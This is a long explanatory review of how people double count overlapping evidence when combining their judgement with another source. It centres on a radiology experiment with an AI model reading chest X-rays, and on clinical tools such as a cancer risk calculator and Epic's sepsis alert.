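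The 87% is about right for independent reports, which raise the odds from 1/9 to 1/9 × 4 × 19, a probability of 89%. The correct figure for dependent reports is unclear because nobody knows how much the first report influenced the second expert. One could read the rating of 46 as a 46% chance that the second expert simply copied. The answer would then be 77% if the senior reported first and 47% if the novice did. Participants may not have meant their ratings that way, but 84% is hard to reconcile with a belief in substantial dependence.

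People who perceived more dependence revised their beliefs somewhat less after the second report, but the correlation was weak (−0.21). Strittmatter and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Pilditch and colleagues about the cause of a plane crash. Participants gave independent reports more weight when the two investigators were equally reliable, but made little use of the distinction between independent and dependent reports when reliability differed. A person working with a model usually faces this harder case, since the person and the model are seldom equally reliable.

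*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025) reports the same gap between noticing that sources share information and taking it into account. In the study, 480 people judged whether a warehouse fire was arson. A first investigator examined an oil-soaked rag and blamed arson. Participants could then hear from a second investigator who had read that report or from one who had not, and they strongly preferred the one who had not. The preference faded only when the new investigators came from other companies and had examined other evidence. Yet participants revised their beliefs by about the same amount whichever report they read.

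Madsen and colleagues also varied whether the later investigators used the same evidence as the first or different evidence, such as the electrical wiring. This comparison is closer to a clinician and a model reading one X-ray, and it made no detectable difference to belief either. The design may have weakened the effects, because every participant read both later reports and had to judge each as if they had not seen the other.

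### Two scouts at a tennis match

People can do better when the overlap between sources is very easy to picture. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, Strueder and Windschitl (2024) asked online participants to estimate a doubles team's chance of winning, with advice from two scouts. In some trials both scouts had watched both players, and in others each scout had watched a different player. A company had paired the players at random, so one player's skill gave no clue about the other's.

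Participants made an estimate after each of the two forecasts. In the first study (241 people), the two scouts always agreed. Participants' second estimates were 0.38 points further from the middle of a nine-point scale than their first when the scouts had separate evidence, and 0.22 points further when they had the same evidence. In the second study (238 people), where the forecasts differed slightly, the shifts were 0.36 and 0.22 points. Both differences were statistically significant, though less consistent for forecasts that the team would probably lose.

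So people drew the distinction in the right direction, but not sharply. Some shift is reasonable even when the scouts watch the same players, because a second scout can notice what the first missed. The studies don't show how large that shift should be. Strueder and Windschitl suspect that earlier researchers found less sensitivity because the overlap in their tasks was harder to see. In work they cite by Budescu and Yu, people's confidence barely changed with how closely related the advisers' evidence was.

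### "Likely" twice and 60% twice

In eight studies with 7,334 participants, reported in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig found that people tend to average numerical forecasts but are more inclined to add up verbal ones. If two advisers both give an event a 60% chance, most people settle on about 60%. If both call it "likely", more people conclude that it is "very likely".

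In one study, summarized by Chicago Booth, the business school where Gaertig worked, two financial advisers both called a rise in a share price "rather likely", which corresponded to 7 on a ten-point scale. Just over 29% of participants then chose 8 or more, compared with about 10% when the forecasts were numerical. So even with verbal forecasts, most people did not go beyond what the advisers had said.

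Nobody has a firm explanation. Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several but found no strong support for any, and they doubt that people think a second "likely" brings more new information than a second 60%. In *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), Teigen and colleagues argue that "likely" draws attention to the event happening and "unlikely" to it not happening, so two phrases with the same direction reinforce each other. Strueder and Windschitl suggest, more simply, that adults average two numbers because they know how to and have no other ready-made way to combine them.

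In Strueder and Windschitl's first study, whether the scouts gave their forecasts in words or numbers had a larger effect than whether they shared evidence. Participants shifted by 0.45 points after verbal forecasts and 0.15 after numerical ones. The format did not change how much attention participants paid to the overlap in evidence.

If this carries over to AI, a radiologist who already thinks a tumour is likely may become more confident after reading a model's "likely malignant" than after reading "70%". A number would then be the safer format when the model works from the same image as the radiologist. But none of these experiments tested this. Participants combined two other people's opinions, and people who have already formed their own view may treat a second opinion differently.

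### When people count too little

Averaging protects against overconfidence but wastes any new evidence the model adds. Suppose a person and an equally capable model each start from even odds and arrive at 80%. The correct combined figure is 80% if their evidence overlaps completely, 86% if they share half of it, and 94% if they share none. Someone who averages will say 80% in all three cases. The engineers' cautious rule for unknown correlation also wastes new evidence.

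Averaging does not guarantee a good estimate, though. Enke and Zimmermann's students went wrong by averaging four numbers when three of them already included A's figure. Averaging can also fail with a weak model. In the earlier example with 20 and 10 cues, nine of them shared, a plain average of the two readings gives each shared cue three times the weight of a cue that only the person has. The expected squared error (leaving prior beliefs aside) rises from 1.0 for the person alone to 1.2 for the average.

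Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, show that people sometimes give related sources too little weight. Their participants predicted a company's earnings from two groups of forecasts, ten in all. In most versions, the errors in one group were independent, while the forecasts in the other shared part of their error. Participants relied too much on the correlated forecasts when the correlation was strong or moderate and too little when it was weak.

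Hossain and Okui attribute people's apparent overreaction to weak correlation to two errors. In their best-fitting model, people ignore correlation almost completely and also underestimate how much sources differ in precision, roughly as if they mistook standard deviations for variances. With the experiment's figures and five forecasts in each group, the correlated group should get 28% of the weight when the correlation is strong and 61% when it is weak. A person who makes both errors gives it 58% in either case, which is far too much when the correlation is strong and slightly too little when it is weak. An experiment with only a weakly correlated pair of sources could therefore miss correlation neglect entirely.

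Hossain and Okui then showed each participant the average prediction of everyone in the session. The others had seen different forecasts, so the best response was to adopt the average. Participants instead kept 19% to 26% of the weight on their own first prediction. The average already included that prediction, so they counted their own evidence twice and gave other people's too little weight. Similarly, a clinician who sticks too closely to their own reading could underuse a model and still double count the evidence they have in common.

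*Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) tested whether people ignore the relationship between two lotteries because they reason from similar past cases. Participants valued one lottery after seeing past results from both, knowing whether the two were related. Their valuations showed no sign of this neglect, but they also did not fit correct Bayesian reasoning when the lotteries were negatively correlated.

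### From number puzzles to X-rays

The best evidence for double counting comes from tasks in which people had all the information they needed to avoid it. A clinician using a model rarely has that information, so neglect could be worse in practice. The prompts that worked so well in Bonn may help less in a hospital, because a radiologist who notices the overlap still cannot correct for it exactly.

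Enke and Zimmermann asked students for a best guess, but not how sure they were. Their results are therefore more relevant to estimates, such as the width of a tumour, than to the extra confidence a clinician might gain when a model agrees. The doctor and arson studies asked for probabilities, but the correct answer depends on details that the stories don't specify.

Expertise could reduce the bias or make it worse. Radiologists know which shadows mislead people and may learn where a program goes wrong, much as the investors in Weber and colleagues' study learned from sampling. But to learn this way, they would have to compare their own readings with the model's output and the confirmed diagnosis for many patients, and probably few do. Statistical training doesn't guarantee that people will account for correlation. Hossain and Okui quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, who admitted after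 the 2016 US presidential election that he and a colleague had ignored the correlation between early-voting tallies when updating their forecast.

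## The radiology experiment that measured the error

Agarwal and colleagues looked for double counting by having 227 radiologists read real chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions. They used the answers to work out how the radiologists combined the model's reading with their own. The study first appeared in July 2023, and its latest revision is from August 2026.

### What the radiologists saw

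The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospital system. Radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes.

The model was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers published in 2019 and trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several findings from the image alone, so the clinical history was private information in the sense used earlier. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough in the history points towards pneumonia, while cancer becomes more likely without one.

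The instructions explained that the model's only input was the X-ray. Before starting, every radiologist had to correctly answer a true-or-false question about this. The radiologists also saw figures on the model's accuracy and fifty sample X-rays with its predictions.

For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something wrong with the heart or the middle of the chest).

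To see how someone updates, a researcher needs that person's answer for the same X-ray with and without the model. But a radiologist who reads an X-ray twice may remember it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran three versions of the experiment:

| Version | Radiologists | Patients each | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 159 | 60 | Different patients in each of the four conditions |
| Two-week gaps | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
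| Before and after | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the model, then with it |

The gaps between sessions seem to have been long enough for radiologists to forget the model's predictions, since they moved towards a prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The before-and-after version of the experiment doesn't depend on forgetting, but it can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of a second look.

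Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, while the 33 in the version with gaps worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. As a group, the radiologists were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays.

Accuracy here means agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, who read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the five specialists' probabilities for it averaged above 50%.

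### A better reader that did not help

The model's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists it was assisting. This means that, given a random patient with the finding and a random patient without it, the model assigned the first a higher probability 85% of the time. A formula that optimally combined a radiologist's reading with the model's reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the model alone.

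When the radiologists saw the model's prediction, the average gap between their probability and the model's shrank by 18.3%, but their answers came no closer to the specialists' verdict. If the verdict counts as 1 for present and 0 for absent, the radiologists' probabilities differed from it by 0.226 on average when they had only the X-ray. Seeing the model's prediction increased this difference by 0.003, well within the margin of error. The clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%, so additional information could help them.

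The average was flat because two effects cancelled out. When the model gave a finding a probability below 20%, seeing the prediction moved radiologists' assessments closer to those of the specialists. When the model was uncertain, seeing the prediction moved their assessments further away, and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up.

A middling prediction can do harm because it is less neutral than it seems. The specialists found each of the two main findings in about 15% of cases on average, so a prediction of 40%, taken by itself, is evidence for disease. But the radiologist may already have seen and allowed for the shadow that raised the prediction to 40%. When the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their probabilities on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

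Seeing a prediction never makes an ideal reasoner worse off on average, so Agarwal and colleagues take the harm in the middle range as proof that the radiologists were not reasoning ideally. That inference needs some care, because measuring distance from a yes-or-no verdict favours extreme answers. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain shadow have the disease. A radiologist who says 30% every time is 0.42 away from the verdict on average, while one who always says 0% is only 0.30 away. A radiologist who sensibly moved from 0% to 30% would therefore appear to have got worse.

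Counting wrong decisions avoids this problem, but it treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally bad. The radiologists' choices imply that they typically considered a missed finding about twice as bad. They would then be right to follow up some patients who were probably healthy, and the count would score most of those decisions as errors.

A comparison with simulated readers, scored on the same measure, is more convincing. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how the radiologists would have performed if they had correctly accounted for the model reading the same X-ray but had given the model too little weight. Such readers would have improved at every level of the model's prediction, including the middle.

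### Two ways to read the same prediction

The radiologists' and the model's readings were not conditionally independent. Among patients without a given finding, radiologists who had not seen the model's predictions still gave higher probabilities to the X-rays that the model rated higher. The same was true among patients with the finding.

Agarwal and colleagues used their equation for the weighting and overlap errors to test whether radiologists allowed for this. In the equation, d is the weight on the radiologist's own log-odds, and b is the weight on the update, which is the logarithm of the model's likelihood ratio.

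The two hypotheses about the radiologists differ only in which likelihood ratio goes in. Bayes' rule turns each one into a difference between two log-odds. For a radiologist who allows for the shared X-ray:

update = log-odds of disease given the model's prediction and the radiologist's own reading − log-odds given the radiologist's own reading alone

For a radiologist who ignores it:

update = log-odds of disease given the model's prediction alone − log-odds of disease among all patients

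The version that ignores the overlap is easy to calculate because it leaves the radiologist out, but allowing for the overlap requires knowing what the radiologist noticed in the image, which nobody can observe. Agarwal and colleagues used the probabilities that radiologists reported without the model as a stand-in. They trained a classifier on thousands of readings to estimate how often the specialists found disease, given the radiologist's report and the model's prediction. The classifier's inputs included which radiologist made each reading, so it could learn that one person's 40% means more than another's. It made estimates only for patients who were not in its training data.

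A radiologist may also read the same X-ray a little differently on another day. To limit the effect of this chance variation, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of that X-ray to isolate the part of each judgement that was likely to be stable.

They then fitted the equation to 11,420 pairs of judgements from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the model. Each pair consisted of one radiologist's two probabilities for one finding.

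| What the radiologist is assumed to allow for | Weight on the model (b) | Weight on own view (d) | Fit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: treats the two readings as independent | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Own reading of the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Own reading of all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The fit statistic measures how strongly an equation's errors are related to information that should not predict them. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fits far better than either alternative, and tests reject both alternatives at the 0.1% level.

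In that version, radiologists give their own view nearly full weight and the model about a quarter of full weight. So they appear to make both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect, the two errors from the equation.

### Updating in the wrong direction

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the model gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, this estimate raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9.

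Now suppose the radiologist had already looked at the X-ray and put the probability of disease at 50%. When the disease is present on X-rays this radiologist puts at 50%, the model usually gives 70% or 80%. It gives about 30% for one in ten of the sick patients and three in ten of the healthy ones, in this invented example. For this radiologist, the same 30% has a likelihood ratio of one third, so the probability should fall from 50% to 25%.

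A radiologist who ignores the overlap and trusts the model fully will instead raise the estimate to 79%. With the weights from the experiment, 0.88 and 0.26, the estimate is 59%. The error is much smaller, but the radiologist has still moved up when the correct move was down. The protection that discounting offered in the mathematical models is therefore limited, because giving a model less weight can shrink a move in the wrong direction but not reverse it.

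Ignoring the overlap can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, which allows a sharper test to distinguish this error from distrust of the model. A radiologist who uses the correct likelihood ratio but underweights the model always moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If this changes their decision, the new decision is the one an ideal reasoner would make. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing the model's prediction cannot make such a radiologist worse off on average, provided they give their own view full weight. Harm in the cases where ignoring the overlap moves the estimate the wrong way would therefore be hard to explain by distrust alone.

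The researchers sorted the readings by how the two updates compared. The table shows how much the distance from the specialists' verdict changed when the model's prediction was available, so a negative number is an improvement.

| A radiologist who ignored the overlap would move | Share of readings | Observed change | Predicted if they ignore the overlap | Predicted if they only underweight the model |
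|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right way, but no further than is correct | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| The right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| The wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

The predictions for radiologists who ignore the overlap also assume that they give the model too little weight. In more than a fifth of the readings, ignoring the overlap would move radiologists in the wrong direction, and they did get worse in those readings. If they had only underweighted the model, they should have improved. The three observed changes, weighted by their shares of the readings, average about +0.002, which is why the overall average looked flat.

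The fitted equation predicts the correct signs but underestimates the sizes. It predicts a fifth of the improvement in the top row and about half of the harm in the bottom row, so something else probably contributed too.

Chance is one possible explanation. A radiologist's answer without the model helps determine which row a reading falls into, and is also the baseline for measuring the change. If a radiologist happened to read an X-ray unusually badly the first time, that reading would need a large correction, which tends to put it in the top row. A second reading would probably have been better even without the model. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) show how much this reversion to the mean can matter in data from the same experiment, in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. The worst readers seemed to benefit most from the model when the researchers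 measured unaided error and benefit on the same cases, but they found no significant relationship between the two when they used separate cases.

Reversion to the mean could therefore explain part of the improvement in the top row and perhaps some of the worsening in the middle row. It is less clear that this effect would produce the harm in the bottom row.

### Checks on the result

Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the experiment but not the comparison between the versions of the equation. They could in principle have tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, so readers have to judge the result by how well it holds up when the analysis changes.

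The result held up in most of the checks. When the researchers included all the findings for which the model gives a prediction, the version that ignores the overlap still fitted best (7.36 against 31.76 and 32.62), with the same weight of 0.26 on the model. It also fitted best when they looked only at whether the X-ray was abnormal overall, though by a smaller margin (2.97 against 7.86 and 7.22). With a different statistical method, the same version fitted best and the two weights were the same. But under that method, the weight on the model in the version that allows for all findings fell from 0.53 to about zero. The weights in the versions that fitted worse are evidently hard to estimate, so they mean little.

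The researchers also considered whether radiologists might report the higher of their own probability and the model's, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed finding. That would explain why they raised their estimates, but not why they lowered them when the model gave a very low probability of a finding.

In another check, Agarwal and colleagues allowed for the fact that radiologists' percentages don't always match how often the specialists find disease. They converted each radiologist's unaided probability into the frequency it corresponded to and fitted the equation again. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best, but all three versions now fitted badly (93, 551 and 420). The weights in the best version became 0.60 on the model and 0.64 on the radiologist's own view, which leaves hardly any automation neglect. The evidence that radiologists ignore the overlap is therefore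 stronger than the evidence that they give the model only a quarter of its proper weight.

A low weight on the AI's prediction could reflect either distrust or a correction for overlap. In the framework of Kong and colleagues, someone who correctly allows for overlap adds up the same two unadjusted readings as someone who ignores it, but with smaller weights. A radiologist who thinks "it's looking at the same picture as me" and discounts every prediction could therefore look distrustful in the estimates when they were roughly correcting for the overlap.

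That interpretation does not fit the main estimates very well, because a radiologist who correctly allowed for the overlap would also put less weight on their own view, and that weight was 0.88. It fits the recalibrated estimates better, where both weights are near 0.6, but a general reluctance to give extreme probabilities would fit those too. The experiment compares radiologists who completely ignore their own reading of the X-ray with radiologists who completely allow for it, and doesn't estimate how much of the overlap a typical radiologist recognises.

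### What the reported probabilities leave out

The method assumes, without a direct way to check, that once we know the truth and the radiologist's reported probabilities, the model's prediction adds no information about what the radiologist saw. In other words, the probabilities reported on the sliders have to capture everything that the radiologist and the model both took from the X-ray.

This could fail if a radiologist said 40% for two X-rays, one because of a faint shadow that the model also detects and the other because of a blurred edge that it misses. The model's prediction deserves less weight in the first case, and a careful radiologist would give it less. But the classifier receives the same 40% both times, so its "correct" update would be wrong for both X-rays, and the radiologist's good judgement would be counted as error.

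Agarwal and colleagues reduced this risk by using the radiologist's probabilities for all findings, which contain more information about the image than a single number does. This made little difference to the fit, which is mildly reassuring, although even the full set of probabilities leaves out much of what an X-ray shows.

### Specialists as the measure of truth

The five specialists' verdict is also an opinion, but for many findings there is nothing better. Doctors can establish that a heart is enlarged only by imaging, surgery or an autopsy. When a definitive test exists, they order it mostly for patients who already look ill.

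Judged against the specialists' verdict, the model ranks at the 78th percentile of radiologists. It falls to the 43rd or 48th if the average judgement of the other participants is used instead, depending on whether those participants had the clinical history. The claim that most radiologists would have done better to copy the model therefore depends on whose opinion counts as correct.

The lack of an average benefit depends much less on the choice of standard. Across six variations in the standard and the scoring, the model's effect ranged from moving radiologists 0.006 closer to the verdict to moving them 0.019 farther from it. The largest worsening came from a standard built from unaided readings of the X-ray, which penalizes anything that pulls radiologists away from such readings.

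A more awkward problem is that the specialists looked at the same X-rays. If an old scar looks enough like disease to fool the radiologist, the model and the specialists, the study counts all of them as right. Shared false alarms made agreement such weak evidence in the rare-disease example. The study cannot detect the ones that the specialists share, so it may understate the harm from double counting.

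### An old model and a short trial

The registration by Agarwal (2023), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a start date of January 2022, when CheXpert was already about three years old. The model used images shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels and gave only probabilities, without marking where a problem lay. A newer model might overlap with radiologists to a different degree, and an explanation could help them see what it had detected. The exact weights of 0.26 and 0.88 are unlikely to carry over to other software. The tendency to ignore overlap may carry over more easily, since the students in Bonn showed it with no AI involved.

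The trial was also too short to show what radiologists do once they know a program well. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

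If this means that radiologists come to trust software as they use it, automation neglect may be partly due to unfamiliarity. But they may not also learn to allow for the overlap. If they kept ignoring it and only gave the model more weight, then whenever they moved in the wrong direction, they would move further. In the example with the 30% prediction, doubling the weight on the model moves the radiologist's answer from 59% to 67%, when the correct answer is 25%.

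### Who gained from the model

The estimates describe a typical radiologist, but individuals varied. About 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the model on the two main findings. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the weights separately for each radiologist and found that they differed noticeably.

Yu and colleagues tested whether they could predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance, using 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools didn't predict the benefit. Neither did skill without the AI, once they had accounted for regression to the mean.

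The size of the model's error mattered more. When its prediction was within 20 percentage points of the specialists' average, radiologists came about 0.7 points closer to that average with its help. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, they ended up about 17 points further away. This result alone isn't evidence of bias, because even an ideal reasoner would do worse when a usually reliable model is badly wrong. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size, which fits the finding that middling predictions pushed probabilities up. But Yu and colleagues warn that too many things vary together to infer from their results how radiologists think.

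Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-examined the question using all 227 radiologists and a second trait, calibration. In this analysis, a radiologist is well calibrated if their average confidence is close to their accuracy. Better-calibrated radiologists gained more from the model than others of similar accuracy, by about 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation of calibration. Less accurate radiologists also gained more than others of similar calibration, by about 0.7 percentage points per standard deviation of accuracy.

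These associations are modest, and Martin did not register the analysis in advance. Calibration on its own predicted nothing, and its link with improvement was not statistically significant in several subgroups, including the 159 radiologists who never read the same patient twice. The link is plausible, because people who know when they are likely to be wrong can tell when to rely on the model. But calibration here concerns a radiologist's confidence in their own reading, so a perfectly calibrated radiologist could still count the X-ray twice after seeing the model's prediction.

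Martin also reports a small average gain, from 90.09% to 90.61% of judgements correct. This is compatible with the flat result in the main study, because Martin's figures cover all 15 findings instead of two and count only whether a probability falls on the correct side of 50%. Most of the 15 findings are rare, so much of the 90% comes from correctly judging that a finding is absent.

### Faulty updating or a wrong picture of the model

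Agarwal and colleagues leave open why the radiologists behaved as they did. The radiologists may have combined the evidence badly, or they may have combined it sensibly but with a mistaken idea of what the model does. A radiologist who believes that the model mostly detects patterns invisible to the human eye has some reason to treat its prediction as nearly independent of their own reading, even though both are based on the same X-ray.

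Before starting, the radiologists had to answer a question that showed they knew what went into the model. They were not tested on how the model responds to images they find suspicious, and they had little chance to learn this. If a finding appears in about 15% of X-rays, the fifty samples would have included only seven or eight examples of it, some of them obvious. Even a radiologist who kept the overlap in mind would have struggled to tell when a prediction of 30% should count against disease.

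The two explanations call for different remedies. Radiologists who misunderstand the model might improve with enough feedback on past cases. But if the problem is how people combine evidence, understanding the model better may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone. This assumes radiologists behave as they did in the experiment, and the researchers expect the answer to change if training can correct the mistakes.

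## Other clinical studies: agreement as reassurance, and models that echo the clinician

Unlike the chest X-ray experiment, most clinical studies record too little to estimate how people combine evidence. Some still show that clinicians become more confident when a model agrees with them, and others show that a model can agree partly because it echoes the clinician.

### Reassurance in intensive care

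In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud while they planned treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor worked through four real cases from hospital records, three of them with AI output. The output might be a risk score, a list of unusual features, a recommended treatment or a summary of what other clinicians had done for similar patients.

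When doctors agreed with the AI, most often they already had a plan, the output matched it, and they became more confident. The researchers call this confirmation. One doctor who was inclined to withhold fluids saw that most clinicians had done the same, and said this "gives me a little reassurance". Another felt surer about trying fluids before blood-pressure drugs because the model predicted that the patient wouldn't need the drugs.

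It was reasonable for the doctors to gain some confidence. The model worked by finding the 100 most similar patients in the archive, using vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and treatments. The doctor could see much the same information about the patient, but not what had happened to those 100 others. The study didn't measure how much confidence the doctors gained, so it can't show whether they gained too much.

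The summaries of other clinicians' choices can lead to a second kind of double counting. All the archived patients came from one academic medical centre, where doctors presumably share training and habits. If 60 of 100 similar patients received fluids, that is partly evidence of local custom, so the 60 decisions shouldn't count as 60 separate judgements.

For routine decisions that guidelines already cover, the doctors mainly wanted the AI to confirm what they were doing. Agreement is least informative in these cases, because a model built from the records of doctors who follow the guidelines will usually suggest the standard treatment.

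Doctors often said they agreed with the output but that it had not influenced them, and the researchers did not count those cases as confirmation. People are not very good at noticing what influences them, so confirmation may have been more common than the study suggests.

### Family doctors and a cancer calculator

In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) measured how far doctors move towards a model's figure. They gave 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England 20 short descriptions of patients who might have bowel cancer. For each description, the GP estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the disease, and gave the narrowest range that almost certainly contained that estimate. The GP then saw the figure from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and could revise both answers.

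On average, the GPs moved their estimates 54% of the way to the calculator's figure, which is close to giving it and their own judgement equal weight. But they ended up near the middle in only 12% of responses. They didn't move at all in 29%, and they adopted the calculator's figure in 27%.

Pálfi and colleagues conclude that the best weight on the calculator was probably close to 100%, so equal weighting gave it too little. Equal weighting makes sense for two equally good judges, but the GPs had hardly any private information to add, because the descriptions contained almost nothing that the calculator did not use. The calculator was also a much better guide to how often a set of symptoms means cancer, because its developers had derived it from the records of 2.5 million patients. The GPs' first estimates differed from its figures by 16.5 percentage points on average, although the typical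 patient's risk was only about 4%.

People and models can therefore draw different evidence from the same data, so shared data is only a rough guide to how much their evidence overlaps. A GP and a calculator may both use a patient's weight loss, but if the GP misjudges how often weight loss means cancer, the calculator's figure is still informative.

The weights are also a poor measure of double counting, because someone who double counts would often end up beyond both figures. Suppose that one patient in a hundred has bowel cancer before the doctor considers the symptoms, and that the GP and the calculator both put this patient's risk at 20%. Treating the two readings as independent would raise the estimate to 86%. The GPs plainly did not reason like that, since only about 3% of their final estimates fell outside the gap between their own first figure and the calculator's. They seem to have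 chosen one figure or blended the two, much as people do with numerical forecasts from two advisers.

Cases in which the GP and the calculator agreed exactly would be the most useful for detecting double counting. They made up 7% of responses, but the weight is undefined when the two agree, so the calculation excluded them.

The ranges are more relevant to reassurance. Their average width fell from 18.5 to 16.0 points after the GPs saw the calculator's figure, and they narrowed more when the figure was close to the GP's own. This looks like extra confidence from agreement, but it might be justified, because the question was about a frequency and a good calculator is strong evidence about that. But GPs who fully trusted the calculator would have become just as confident after a disagreement, by adopting its figure. Checking how often the narrower ranges still contained the right answer would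 show whether the GPs became overconfident.

Half the GPs read an explanation of how the calculator worked, including that it used the patient's risk factors and symptoms, but this made no detectable difference to how much they changed their judgements. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment also knew what data their model used, and apparently still ignored the overlap with their own information.

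*Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), a companion paper on the same experiment, found that as the GPs worked through the cases, their first estimates moved closer to the calculator's. This is encouraging if the aim is to teach doctors about risk, but it makes later agreement weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because by then the GP's estimate comes partly from the calculator.

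The effect on decisions was smaller. The GPs' inclination to refer the patient changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time. English guidelines use a referral threshold of 3%, so an estimate can fall from 30% to 10% without changing what the GP should do.

### Models trained on what clinicians do

QCancer and a GP overlap because they consider the same symptoms. A model that reads hospital records can also pick up a doctor's suspicions from the tests the doctor orders and the drugs they prescribe.

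Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual hour are less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count. Someone was worried enough to order the test at that hour, and that worry can predict survival better than the result does.

To see how much a model can learn from such actions, the researchers trained models on billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. The records listed the tests, drugs and procedures from the first day but none of the results. The models also had basic details about the patient and the hospital.

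| Outcome | AUC using billing records | AUC of published models using full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Models trained without any test results came fairly close in accuracy to models trained on full records. This doesn't prove that the full-record models get most of their accuracy from clinicians' suspicions, because the two sets of models used different hospitals and patients, and a long bill also reflects how ill someone is. But the comparison gives hospitals a useful benchmark. If a model with full records predicts no better than one trained on bills, its predictions may give clinicians little information they haven't already acted on.

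Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor. The doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model still reports a high risk because the order is in the record. If the doctor takes the warning as new evidence, they mistake their own discarded suspicion for a second opinion. Engineers call this kind of loop data incest, though here it involves only one person.

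### Sepsis alerts that arrive after the suspicion

The best-documented case is the sepsis model that Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The first version's predictors included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well Epic's sepsis model did before clinicians had acted, using data from 77,000 adults in hospital. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model appeared accurate when the scoring included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* puts the accuracy at 62% for data from before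 the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, compared with 50% for chance, for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said the team thought some of the model's data probably reflected what clinicians already suspected. Epic replied that other organisations had found that the same model benefited patients. Both could be right, because an alert might prompt staff on a busy ward to act on a suspicion sooner without being evidence that the suspicion is correct.

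*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* looked at the timing of alerts in two county emergency departments in 2023. The median lead time was zero minutes, so about half the alerts came at or after the onset of sepsis.

In an invented example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis and orders a lactate test, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect it. Across the hospital, the alert fires for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 6. But if the order itself sets off the alert, it fires for nearly everyone whose doctor has ordered the test, sick or not, and the ratio among those patients is close to 1. The probability should stay at about 20%, but a doctor who treats the alert as independent evidence will count their own suspicion twice and raise the probability to 60%.

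Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. When the model correctly flagged a patient, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. So the new version seems to do much more than repeat what clinicians already think.

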